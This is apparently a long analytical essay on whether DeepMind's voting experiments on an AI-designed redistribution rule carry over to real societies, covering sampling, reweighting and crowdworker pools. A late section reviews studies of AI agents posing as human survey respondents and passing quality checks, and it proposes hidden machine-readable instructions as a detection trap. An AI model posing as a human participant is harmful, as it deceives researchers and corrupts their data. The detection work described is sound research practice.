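*Spectators versus stakeholders with/without information*, by Becchetti, Degli Antoni and colleagues, reports a similar effect of information. Spectators tended to favour rewarding talent above a guaranteed minimum, as did stakeholders who did not know what each option would pay them, though to a lesser extent. Once players knew the payoffs, most chose or switched to the criterion that paid them best.

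Voters in the DeepMind game were stakeholders who knew their endowments, knew that these would not change, and had seen ten rounds of payouts from each referee. They saw one another only as icons on a screen. Konow, Saijo and Akai (2020), in *Equity versus Equality*, found that stakeholders who had met and talked to the people they were sharing with divided money more equally with them than anonymous stakeholders did, but behaved more selfishly towards outsiders.

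People with a stake can still choose impartially if they don't know what their stake is. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes the best-known version of this idea, the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Rawls held that just principles are the ones people would agree on if they did not know their own status, race, assets or abilities. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this idea with 2,508 people. Participants who did not know their own position more often chose principles for AI that prioritized the worst-off, and more often stood by their choice on reflection. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the difference to concern for fairness rather than to politics or attitudes to risk.

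The DeepMind game could easily have included a veil of ignorance. If the researchers had announced before the vote that they would redraw the endowments for the last four rounds, each player in an unequal group would have had a three-in-four chance of becoming a tail player, and so a reason to consider both positions. Votes cast under those conditions would come much closer to measuring players' views about how a group should share.

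### Endowments that nobody earned

Players in the DeepMind game received their endowments by luck. In the Brown University experiment by Durante and colleagues, students chose a separate tax rate for each of four ways of assigning income: a random draw, the average income of their home area, a general knowledge quiz and the video game Tetris. When the analysis included only arbitrary incomes, the weight students put on their own income fell from 81 to 73 percent, and the weight they put on the poorest rose from 3 to 10 percent.

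Head players received the larger endowment by chance. Few settings seem more favourable to the liberal egalitarian rule. Wealth outside the game comes from a mixture of luck, inheritance and work, and people disagree about the proportions. Players who are happy to redistribute a windfall may be less willing to redistribute wages.

### Learning a rule by playing under it

Players had to work out each rule from the numbers on the screen, and there are signs that many didn't. In the survey, they judged the HCRM more "transparent or predictable" than the strict egalitarian rule, a result Koster and colleagues call perhaps incongruous. The strict egalitarian referee did nothing, so the panels showing earnings before and after its action were identical in every round. Either players failed to recognise an equal split, or they chose the referee they liked regardless of the question.

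A vote based on experience also depends on who else was in the group, so HCMD-zero could train on votes between two games with identical rules.

Koster and colleagues consider the objection that players might have voted differently if the rules had been described to them. They cite a long literature on how people's choices differ when they read about options instead of trying them, especially when risk is involved. They answer that some AI-designed rules may be impossible to put into words, and that the results would depend on the researcher's wording. Because a legislature can't pass a tax law that nobody can write down, the first point counts against such rules more than it answers the objection.

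The common-pool study hints at how much an explanation might matter. Its players preferred the one-line formula even to the retrained AI manager, which produced higher takings. They rated the formula fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were keener to play with it again.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that people put principle ahead of money. Each group met one manager and rated it on a five-point scale, so no player voted or compared the two. The written explanation of the formula described when it would be generous and when it would be strict, while Koster and colleagues made the explanation of the AI "intentionally less informative". The formula also shared the takings more equally, so a higher total under the AI doesn't mean that the typical player earned more. Players may have been responding to the equality, to the explanation or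 to their own earnings.

Players in the 2022 study also did not know that one of the referees was an AI. Koster and colleagues accept that some might have favoured a human referee simply because it was human, but add that people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for humans. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied how people judge machines that divide money. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated the social appropriateness of 11 ways to split £10. Half rated splits chosen by a person, and the rest rated splits chosen on a person's behalf by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm rather than their own taste. They judged the machine's splits less appropriate,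 although the most common answers did not change.

In a second experiment, one side made an offer that the other could reject, leaving both with nothing. Participants thought it more appropriate for a person to reject a machine's offer than a human's, but they judged a rejection by a machine no less appropriate than one by a person. The HCRM both divides money and penalizes free riders, so people who took the same view of it might object to the first role and accept the second. The comparison is loose, however, because the machine in the experiment acted for one side rather than as a neutral referee like the HCRM.

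### The case for paid, self-interested votes

Real elections are partly self-interested too. Durante and colleagues point out that where a few people earn far more than the rest, a majority can gain by redistributing from the richest. They list this motive, along with insurance and social concerns, as an explanation for redistribution in democracies. If self-interested votes are acceptable for choosing a government, it seems odd to require less selfish motives in a coin game. Payment also gives players a stake in their choices. Someone who tells a pollster that they favour equality gives up nothing, and Tacchetti and colleagues warn that the preferences people report may not match their behaviour.

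The comparison with elections is weak in one respect, because a single vote almost never decides a national election. A citizen who votes on principle and against their own interest therefore loses next to nothing. In the DeepMind game, each vote moved the odds by 25 percentage points, so voting on principle could reduce a player's expected earnings. The amount was small. If the full £8 had been spread evenly over the 34 rounds, the last four rounds would have been worth 94 pence, and a single vote at most about 24 pence. Even with so little at stake, players voted mostly for their own benefit.

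Because the players are paid, their votes are good evidence of which rule people will choose for themselves in this game. Whether the votes also support using the rule elsewhere depends on why the players voted as they did. Judgements about fairness might carry some weight for people who never played, but if the votes mainly reflect what each player earned, they are relevant only to people in similar positions who would face similar payoffs. The players also differ from voters in an election, who at least belong to the society that will live with the result.

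### Majorities and minorities

When people vote in their own interest, counting votes favours the largest group. Koster and colleagues call this danger the "tyranny of the majority" and think it is less acute when the poorer players are the majority, as poorer people are in real income distributions. In the preprint's longer discussion, they neither recommend nor reject adding minority protections to the AI's objective, and they concede that there is no straightforward solution.

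The experiment's design did reduce the problem in two ways. The AI was rewarded for the expected number of votes rather than the number of groups won, so a head player's vote counted as much as anyone else's. The network also could not treat a player differently because of their seat, for example by never paying player 2. But its inputs included endowments, so it could still treat the head player differently for being rich.

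The vote between the HCRM and the rational mechanism shows how much leverage the head player had. In unequal groups, the rational mechanism paid mainly the tail players. Head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. Across all conditions, the HCRM won 57.2 percent of the 736 votes.

No group in the final votes had a poor minority, since every unequal group had one rich player and three poorer ones. Some pilot groups came closer, with endowments of 10, 9, 8 and 3 coins. A vote among players with 10, 10, 10 and 2 coins would test more directly whether an AI trained this way neglects the poorest player.

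Constraints to protect such a player would also bring back the difficulty that voting was supposed to remove. Under this method, a researcher would have to decide which groups deserve protection and how many of the majority's votes to give up for it.

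## What must hold for a result to carry over

An argument from the coin game to a society has three steps:

1. Most players in the experiment chose the AI's rule over a rival.
2. The society does not differ from the experiment in any way that would reverse this result.
3. So most people in the society would choose the AI's rule over the rival.

The votes establish only step 1. Step 2 is an assumption about the society, and more votes from the same kind of players in the same game would not test it. Researchers tend to respond by listing what might go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observe in *External Validity* that researchers look prudent when they cite threats but invite criticism when they state the conditions under which a result would carry over. Anyone who wants to use the result still needs to know those conditions.

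### Four ways to differ

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide the ways a study can differ from its target into people, treatment, outcome and context. They want researchers to name the target first, since no experiment is valid for every purpose. The table uses a national income tax as the target.

| Difference in | The game | A national income tax | What must hold |
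|---|---|---|---|
| People | Online participants in the UK and US | Everyone who pays or benefits | The rule appeals equally to players and to similar people who did not play |
| Treatment | A referee dividing at most 64 coins | A tax law, with returns to file and ways to avoid paying | The simplified rule has the same effect as the real one |
| Outcome | One vote, after ten rounds under each rule | Support that lasts for years | The effect on the vote equals the effect on lasting support |
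| Context | Four anonymous strangers | A state with parties, courts and a history | The setting matters only through features that researchers have measured and allowed for |

Whether a feature belongs under people or context depends on whether it varied in the experiment. If it did, researchers can see how the result changes with it and adjust for a target where it is more or less common. If it didn't, the data can't show its effect, and any adjustment has to rest on theory or other studies. Koster and colleagues used five levels of inequality, so they could see how the vote changed with inequality. All their groups had four players, so they could not see how it changed with group size.

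Even with random assignment, most experiments estimate an effect only for people who agreed to join, as Al-Ubaydli and List (2012) point out in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*. Their example is Head Start, an American preschool programme. Parents who expect it to help their child may be more likely to enrol them, and if those parents are right, the effect on enrolled children overstates what the programme would do for the rest.

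Statistical adjustment does little about differences in treatment and outcome. Egami and Hartman advise researchers to make both as close to the target as possible when designing an experiment. The online appendix to *Elements of External Validity* discusses a laboratory study by Kanthak and Woon, in which students could volunteer to solve problems for their group. Women were less willing to volunteer if the group would elect its representative, unless running cost nothing and the campaign was completely truthful. Voting was anonymous, which kept prejudice against women out of the experiment and helped to isolate their aversion to elections. In a real election, that prejudice could have a much larger effect than the aversion, or make the aversion worse. A coin game simplifies a redistribution rule in the same way, since no player can hide income from the referee.

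Egami and Hartman found that only 11 percent of the experimental studies published in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019 included a formal analysis of external validity.

### The transport formula

When the difference lies in the people, there is a standard correction. Pearl and Bareinboim introduce it with a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. The trial gives the effect for each age group. To estimate the effect in New York, take those effects and average them using New York's age distribution:

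P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*), summed over all values of *z*

Here *x* is the treatment, and "do" means an experimenter imposed it. The outcome is *y*, the type of person is *z*, and the asterisk marks the target population. The result in the target population equals the average of the results for each type of person, weighted by each type's share of that population.

An invented example shows what the correction can do. Suppose 70 percent of conditional cooperators and 40 percent of other people back a rule.

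| | Support for the rule | Share of the sample | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Others | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| **Result of the vote** | | **61%** | **49%** |

The rule wins the vote comfortably in the sample but narrowly loses it in the population, even though no voter's preference has changed. It loses wherever conditional cooperators make up less than a third of voters.

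The formula is valid only if people of the same type respond in the same way in both places. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example of how easily this can fail, age determines how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers measured only language skill, which tends to go with age. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the cities differ in age, the result needs some correction. The data on skill look the same in both cases, so researchers need outside knowledge of why the cities differ to tell which case applies.

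Researchers who want to reweight votes can't directly observe who is a conditional cooperator, so they will probably have to weight by something else, such as age, education or an answer to a question about trust. But thirty-year-olds who do paid tasks online may not be as cooperative as those who don't, and weighting by age won't correct for any such difference.

A rule affects how much players contribute, so their contributions under it can't simply be used as a measure of their type. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss the equivalent medical case, in which a drug affects a disease by changing a biological marker, *z*. To carry the result over to a target population, each level of the marker must be weighted by the share of people who would have it under treatment, not the share who have it now. The corresponding shares for contributions are unknown when nobody in the target population has lived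 under the redistribution rule.

### Why reweighting players is not enough

In the invented example, support stayed at 70 and 40 percent while the population changed. Assuming fixed rates might be reasonable for a drug, since one patient's response usually doesn't depend on who else is in the trial. But in a group game, players' earnings depend on who they play with.

In a game where four players each have 10 coins, a player who always gives everything ends each round with 16 coins under the libertarian rule, whatever the others do. Under equal sharing, the same player ends with 16 only if the other three also give everything, and with 4 if they give nothing. Compared with equal sharing, the libertarian rule therefore gives this player 12 more coins a round among free riders and no more among full contributors. Koster and colleagues found that players voted largely according to their own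 payouts, so a different mix of players should change how people of the same type vote.

To see how large the error could be, suppose that each additional conditional cooperator among a player's three partners changes the player's chance of backing the rule by 10 percentage points. With random grouping, a player has 2.1 such partners on average in the sample and 0.9 in the population, so support within each type shifts by 12 points. The direction depends on the rule:

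| | Support among conditional cooperators | Support among others | Result in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting alone | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Rule works best in cooperative groups | 58% | 28% | 37% |
| Rule works best where there are free riders to restrain | 82% | 52% | 61% |

In the last row, the two changes cancel out, so the rule does exactly as well as in the sample. Reweighting the players would have changed a result that was already correct.

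One remedy is to reweight whole groups instead of individuals, sorting them by how many conditional cooperators they contain. This works only if the experiment includes enough groups of every kind, which statisticians call overlap. Random grouping with the invented shares would produce the following mixes.

| Conditional cooperators in a group of four | Groups in the sample | Groups in the population |
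|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 0.8% |

About 65 percent of groups in the population would have at most one conditional cooperator, but only 8 percent of groups in the sample would. The contest between the HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule had 1,744 votes, equivalent to 436 groups of four. In a sample of that size, only three or four groups would have no conditional cooperators, and researchers would have to use those few groups to estimate the result for a quarter of the groups in the population. They could avoid this by measuring people's types first and then forming groups with every mix of types.

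None of these corrections for personal characteristics is possible with the data from the 2022 study. Koster and colleagues recruited people in the UK and US through two platforms over about eight months and recorded no personal information about them, so nobody can reweight the votes by age, income or politics, or check whether those are the characteristics that matter.

The study did record what players gave in the tutorial, before either referee appeared. A player's first contribution, made before seeing what anyone else did, could serve as a rough measure of type. But using it would require knowing how people in the target population would choose in the same round. Finding that out would mean running the game with a representative sample of them, and it would then be simpler to have that sample vote as well.

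Endowments are the exception, because the researchers assigned them to whole groups and reported the votes separately for each set of endowments. The HCRM's narrow lead over the liberal egalitarian rule depends on how many groups the researchers assigned to each set, and it disappears if the most unequal groups get enough weight.

### Existence, direction and size

How much this matters depends on the claim. The most modest claim is that an AI can design a rule that people prefer, in at least one setting, to some rules written by people. A single sound experiment is enough to establish this, and the result doesn't have to carry over to any other setting. The journal article's "proof of concept" is this kind of claim.

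A bigger claim is that people in some target population would prefer the AI's rule to a particular alternative. This claim is about the direction of an effect, and it requires step 2 of the argument. A claim about how much better the rule would do is bigger still. Governments often need to know this, because a rule that is only slightly better may not be worth the cost of introducing it. The appendix to *Elements of External Validity* gives the basic calculation, which multiplies the average effect in the target population by the value of each unit of effect and then subtracts the average cost.

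Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that critics often hold experiments to the wrong standard. Most laboratory experiments, they write, aim to find the direction of an effect, and few experimenters expect its size to be the same elsewhere. Even Steven Levitt and John List, the economists whose criticism they are answering, accept that the direction of an effect is likely to carry over.

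Kessler and Vesterlund start from an outcome with many causes, Y = f(X₁, X₂, … X_N), where the experimenter varies X₁ and holds the others fixed. For the size of the effect to carry over, X₁ must act separately from all the other causes, and each additional unit of it must have the same effect. The direction carries over under less demanding conditions. It is enough that more of X₁ always moves Y the same way and that no change in the other causes reverses this. They give the example of auctions in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. Students and oil executives may differ in how often they make this mistake, but adding bidders should increase the number who make it in either group.

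This defence is strong for many experiments but weaker for those that compare institutions, as two of Kessler and Vesterlund's own cases show. In theory and in the laboratory, charity auctions in which every bidder pays raised more money than other ways of fundraising. In the field they raised less because potential donors chose not to take part, which the laboratory had not allowed for. In the second case, sealed-bid auctions brought in more money in the laboratory than Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. A field study found the opposite. Katok and Kwasnica later produced both results in the laboratory by changing how fast the price fell. It had fallen by around 1 or 2 percent of its maximum every second in the original experiments, and by about 5 percent a day in the field.

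Kessler and Vesterlund conclude that the laboratory method did not fail in either case. The first experiments had left out something important about the decision, and the contradiction helped researchers find it. That answer is good for a scientist, who can run another experiment, but less reassuring for a charity that has already chosen its auction based on the first result.

Vote results are also harder to carry over than results on auction revenue or contributions. If a rule makes some people give more and nobody give less, its average effect can't become negative when the mix of people changes. But a vote share averages people who want opposite things. Of those who chose between the HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule, 45.5 percent wanted the liberal egalitarian one, so a different mix of people can reverse the result.

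The result against the liberal egalitarian rule fails Kessler and Vesterlund's condition even within the experiment, because changing the endowments turned the HCRM's clear win into a defeat. Against each of the other two rules, the HCRM won more than half the votes at every level of inequality.

Egami and Hartman propose a test of how consistent such a pattern is. Researchers run the comparison under several deliberately varied conditions and calculate how many show an effect in the predicted direction, allowing for the number of tests. Applied roughly to the published votes, the test supports a preference for the HCRM over the libertarian rule in all five endowment conditions (narrowly), over the strict egalitarian rule in four, and over the liberal egalitarian rule in two. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats votes within a group as independent. The test also assumes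 that the effect in the target lies within the range of effects seen in the experiment. Five sets of endowments may cover the inequality of many societies, but they don't cover other differences.

A sensitivity analysis can show how unrepresentative the players would have to be for the result to change. Statisticians are still developing versions of it for external validity, such as the one in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026). Suppose again that two types of people differ by 30 points in their support for the HCRM, and ignore any effect of the mix on earnings. The HCRM would lose its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule if the type that favours the HCRM were 15 percentage points less common in the population than among the players. The gap would have to be 36 points to erase its lead over the libertarian rule, and 54 points for the strict egalitarian one.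 A gap of 54 points would be extraordinary, but one of 15 is easy to imagine between people who do paid tasks online and everyone else.

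## Who the online players are

Everyone who voted on the HCRM came from Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), websites where people do short tasks for pay. Koster and colleagues kept no record of who these people were, so most of the evidence about them comes from other research on the same websites. The common-pool study used only Prolific. Its preprint, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, reports 4,952 participants and average pay of around £15 an hour.

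### From a website to a set of votes

To have their vote counted, a person had to live in the UK or US, have an account, be at a screen when the task appeared, and be willing to spend half an hour on it for up to £8. They then had to wait in an online lobby until three others arrived. Players had two minutes to respond to each screen, or four for the vote, and anyone who ran out of time twice was replaced by a bot that chose at random. Koster and colleagues left games with missing data out of the analysis, so a player's vote counted only if the other three also stayed to the end.

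*Conducting interactive experiments online* (Arechar, Gächter and Molleman, 2017) reports figures for most of these steps. The experiment was a four-player public goods game with US workers on MTurk, open only to people whose previous clients had approved at least 90 percent of their work. In a typical session with 100 places, the first 50 people arrived within five minutes. Of those who reached the comprehension questions, 83 percent solved them, and 89 percent of those found a group. At the end, 53 percent of the groups still had all four members. Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 39 percent of the people who reached the questions ended up in the main results.

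The last step loses so many players because the main results exclude every group in which someone dropped out. Only 84 players dropped out, 18 percent of those who started, but about 136 players who had stayed were excluded with them. The common-pool study did much better, losing about 10 percent of its games. That corresponds to fewer than 3 percent of players dropping out, if they do so independently of one another.

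Dropout biases results most when people leave because of the rule they are playing under. Arechar and colleagues looked for this pattern and didn't find it. Players were no more likely to leave when punishment was possible, and leaving was unrelated to their earnings or to the punishment they had given or received. They left mainly when they had to wait, or just after someone else in the group had left.

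That is reassuring, but it comes from a different game. In the 2022 study every group played under both rules, so dropouts could not leave one rule with more patient players than the other. Dropouts could still hide discontent, because a player who quit in disgust at a rule never voted against it, and the other three players' votes were lost too. The common-pool study is more vulnerable to uneven dropout because each group had only one manager. A player whom the proportional rule had cut off for good had little reason to keep paying attention. If such players timed out more often, the remaining games under that rule would be unrepresentative, and we can't tell from the overall loss of 10 percent whether this happened.

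Arechar and colleagues also advise against using bots to replace players who drop out. They let groups continue with fewer members, partly because players who can't tell whether a partner is a person or a bot may behave differently, even in groups that nobody has left.

### More varied than students, but not a cross-section

Snowberg and Yariv's online appendix compares American MTurk users with a representative sample of the US population.

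| | Representative sample | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–25 | 16% | 23% |
| Aged 26–54 | 53% | 70% |
| Aged 65 or over | 13% | 1% |
| No education beyond high school | 20% | 10% |
| Employed | 54% | 67% |
| Retired | 18% | 2% |
| Income under $30,000 | 31% | 48% |

The MTurk sample was younger, poorer and better educated than the national population. It included almost no retired people, which matters for a study of redistribution because they live largely on money that others pay in or that they paid in themselves when they were working. But two-thirds of the MTurk users had jobs and most were over 25, which is seldom true of a student sample. The figures don't cover Prolific or the UK, so they are only a rough guide to who voted on the HCRM.

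These differences matter only if they go with differences in behaviour. Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, gave the same survey to almost all the undergraduates at one university, to the representative sample and to MTurk users, with payments that depended on their answers. The students' choices provided bounds on the other groups' choices, so they can be used to predict that other people will do at least, or at most, as much as students do. Behaviours that were correlated in one sample also tended to be correlated in the others. The two non-student samples gave noisier answers.

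### Generosity, noise and response to a rule

Ranking the rules by contributions would give a different order for crowdworkers than for other people only if the two groups responded differently to a change of rule. If crowdworkers gave two coins more under every rule, the ranking would be the same. Much of the research on participant pools compares average generosity, which is little evidence of whether the groups' responses to rules differ.

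The experiment by Arechar and colleagues is more useful because it also compares responses. In it, 248 MTurk players in complete groups and 72 people in laboratories at Harvard and Yale played the same game. Everyone received 20 points a round, with a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.4, and played ten rounds without punishment followed by ten with it. The bottom two rows of the table show earnings. The paper does not report earnings without punishment, but they follow from the average contributions.

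| | Laboratory | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Given in round 1 | 11.04 | 15.00 |
| Average given without punishment | 8.30 | 12.52 |
| Given in round 10, the last without punishment | 4.63 | 7.85 |
| Given in round 11, the first with punishment | 12.94 | 16.15 |
| Average given with punishment | 16.26 | 17.15 |
| Earned per round without punishment | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Earned per round with punishment | 22.6 | 26.9 |

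The online players were more generous from the first round, before players could react to one another. Their higher average age explains only part of this. But contributions fell at a similar rate in both samples, then jumped by the same 8.3 points when punishment became available. In both, players gave roughly one point more for each extra point the rest of their group had given on average in the previous round.

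Over the full ten rounds, the effect of punishment looks less similar in the two settings. It raised contributions by 8.0 points in the laboratory and 4.6 online, where contributions were already closer to the maximum of 20. Laboratory players used 17 percent of their opportunities to punish and online players only 7 percent, so punishment cost laboratory players about 2.3 points a round and online players about 0.6.

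In both pools, therefore, contributions were higher and earnings lower with punishment than without it, but the difference in earnings was about four times as large in the laboratory. Since players in the DeepMind game voted mostly on what they had earned, a vote on punishment might have gone heavily against it at Harvard and been close on MTurk.

The comparison is limited because there were only 18 laboratory groups, and the two samples differed in who the players were, where they played and what a point was worth. Punishment also always came second, so part of the jump may be due to starting afresh rather than to punishment.

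In *From the Field to the Lab*, Frigau, Medda and Pelligra (2019) repeated in the laboratory an experiment that others had run with a representative sample. It used dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. The two groups showed the same general tendencies, but when giving cost the dictator money or earned them some, a larger share of the laboratory subjects than of the general population followed their self-interest.

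A redistribution rule works largely by changing what it costs to give. If students respond more strongly to that cost than most people do, the rule will look more effective with students than it would be elsewhere. Frigau and colleagues attribute some of their laboratory students' sensitivity to this cost to their all being economics majors. Crowdworkers may therefore be closer to the general population in this respect, but the experiment didn't include any.

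Random votes shrink a majority, but they can reverse it only by chance in a small sample. If a fifth of the players had voted at random, the HCRM's 54.5 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule would mean 55.6 percent among the other players, and its 66 percent against equal sharing would mean about 70 percent.

Careless contributions change what everyone else earns. A player with 10 coins who picks a number at random gives less than half about 45 percent of the time. The HCRM returns almost nothing to players who give that little, while equal sharing gives them the same share as everyone else. Having many careless players could therefore change which of the two rules the others prefer. Arechar and colleagues found no evidence that their online players chose more randomly than the laboratory ones, but the online players they compared had already passed a comprehension test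 and stayed for twenty rounds.

There is a good case for using crowdworkers. They cover a wider range of ages and circumstances than students, and the main effects of a well-known rule change also appear among them. They are also cheaper: Arechar and colleagues spent $47 on each usable group online and $80 in the laboratory, where pay was higher. Low costs allowed Koster and colleagues to test the HCRM against four rivals at five levels of inequality, which few university laboratories could have done with students. Replacing crowdworkers with students would probably not change the winner for a result as clear as the one against equal sharing. The narrow result against the liberal egalitarian rule might not hold, and none of these comparisons between pools involved a vote.

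### Players who have seen the game before

Many people on these websites have taken part in hundreds of academic studies. MTurk has more than 500,000 workers, but Stewart and colleagues (2015, cited in Arechar and colleagues) estimate that the average laboratory samples from a population of only about 7,300. The 2022 study needed 4,776 players for its first three experiments and about 4,000 more for its pilots, though it recruited from two websites. Koster and colleagues used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part again, but without identifiers they could not be certain that every player was a different person. The lists also would not exclude people who had played public goods games for other researchers.

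Medda, Pelligra and Reggiani (2016), in *Does Experience Affect Fairness, Reciprocity and Cooperation in Lab Experiments?*, compared 67 people at the University of Cologne who had been in at least 15 experiments with 67 who had been in one to five. The veterans had taken part in 31 on average, and one of them had taken part in 86. Participants played four two-person games and learned the results only at the end. In the dictator game, the veterans gave away 27.5 percent of the money and the others 31.1 percent. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if neither does, 57 percent of the veterans and 63 percent of the others defected. None of the differences was statistically significant.

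Samples this small don't rule out much. For the prisoner's dilemma, a rough calculation puts veterans anywhere from 23 percentage points less likely to defect to 11 points more likely. None of the players were complete novices, and they got no feedback between games, so nobody could learn during the session.

Experience with the same kind of game may matter more than experience in general. Medda and colleagues describe a public goods experiment by Conte and colleagues (2014) in which people who had already played a public goods game or prisoner's dilemma contributed less, expected less from others and predicted their behavior more accurately. Older studies of public goods games had found no such difference. Capraro and colleagues (2014) also found that experienced players in the US cooperated less.

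Such experience could affect a comparison of rules because it can raise giving under one rule and lower it under another. Someone who knows how these games usually go will give less under equal sharing, but should notice sooner that giving is profitable under the libertarian rule. Veterans might therefore make the gap between the two rules look wider than newcomers would. The DeepMind design reduces this problem because even newcomers had played thirty rounds by the time they voted.

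### Whether the players are people

Until recently, researchers worried mainly about careless participants and crude bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself, gave coherent answers and passed the usual quality checks. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, a comment published in January 2026, says that most research platforms ask for little proof that a participant is human.

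Agents that can pass as people in one survey aren't necessarily common on survey platforms. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood never tested whether an agent could build a credible account on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also want researchers to distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that someone sends to a survey, and agents that operate on a platform with no person involved. One of the five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

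Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often AI agents answer online surveys. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on a range of AI agents, and kept the five that distinguished the people from the agents. Of the in-person respondents, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. On Prolific, 6 percent of 200 respondents did, which is not reliably different from the in-person rate. On MTurk, where the researchers used the recruitment company CloudResearch, 41 percent of 100 did. The rates on five other platforms were between 9 and 20 percent.

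A person who pastes in an answer can also fail a test, so failing doesn't prove that the respondent was an agent. Still, the contamination changed the results. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed the responses that had failed.

Help from a chatbot is harder to measure and probably more common. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, report that 45 percent of participants in one of their Prolific pilots copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. People also copy and paste for innocent reasons, but some answers included phrases that only a chatbot would write. In other research they cite, up to 24 percent of crowdworkers used a language model after being asked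 not to.

None of this can explain the votes for the HCRM, because the preprint appeared in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. The common-pool preprint followed in 2024, when agents that could operate a browser were still rare. The problem affects anyone who wants to repeat or extend these experiments now.

All of these figures come from surveys and other tasks that people do alone. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of live multiplayer games. One reason to expect trouble there is that a single agent affects the whole group. If 6 percent of players were agents, 22 percent of four-player groups would contain at least one. If 41 percent were agents, 88 percent of groups would. Every human in such a group would be reacting partly to a machine, and its effect on their earnings would influence their votes.

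Agents would also be harder to spot. The best of the five tests analyses how a respondent types, but a player in a coin game only has to choose a number. Players in the common-pool game did this with a slider, and Zhang and colleagues dropped a test based on slider movements as ineffective. Hidden instructions that only a machine can read would still work. Researchers could, for instance, hide an instruction on the screen to contribute exactly 7 coins, then look for players who kept doing so.

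The cost of running an AI agent is less of a deterrent in these games than in surveys. Some commercial agents sometimes passed the tests with a person's help, but the only agent that was never caught was designed by someone who knew the tests in advance. That agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, and it took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with about eight for people. A half-hour game that pays up to £8 could cover the cost of running an agent. A two-minute limit on each screen might not stop a slow agent either.

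Suspicion that some players are machines can distort a game even when all of them are human. Rilla and colleagues expect people to change how much they trust and cooperate when they think their partner in a strategic game is a language model. Arechar and colleagues had a milder version of this worry in 2017. MTurk workers often met studies that deceived them, so the team's advertisement said that all the players would be real. That promise is harder to believe now. If suspicion makes people give less, a rule that penalises low contributions will have more of them to penalise than it had in 2022, and the same vote could have a different result among the same kind of people. Researchers can't easily reassemble the original pool to check this, because MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

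## Cooperation and fairness across countries

Everyone who voted on the HCRM lived in the UK or the US. How well the rule would do in Japan, India or Bolivia depends largely on how much people there give when strangers stand to benefit and which differences in pay they consider fair. Researchers have measured both in dozens of societies, usually with games simpler than DeepMind's.

### Games in small-scale societies

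In the late 1990s, a group of anthropologists and economists ran such games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001) describe the results in *In Search of Homo Economicus*. They mainly used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

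Average offers ranged from 26 percent of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In industrial countries the average is usually about 44 percent. In *Attitudes to inequality*, a review of research on fairness, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) note that all 15 societies departed substantially from selfish behaviour. How much a society traded in markets and how much its members gained from cooperating helped predict how people played, but players' individual characteristics did not.

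Some players treated the games as versions of something they already knew. The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a local collection for a school or a road, and began calling it the harambee game. Their generous contributions may therefore reflect that custom more than how the Orma treat strangers in general. British and American players presumably bring customs to a coin game too, but nobody asked the DeepMind players what the game reminded them of.

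The fieldworkers in the first project adapted the games to their sites, which makes it hard to separate differences between peoples from differences in procedure. A second project, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010), ran three games in 15 populations with more uniform methods. It measured market involvement as the share of calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. Populations that bought more of their food made more equal offers. Members of a world religion also made more equal offers, though not on every measure. Fifteen populations are too few to say with much confidence whether trade, religion or something associated with them explains the more equal offers.

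### Giving to strangers in 42 nations

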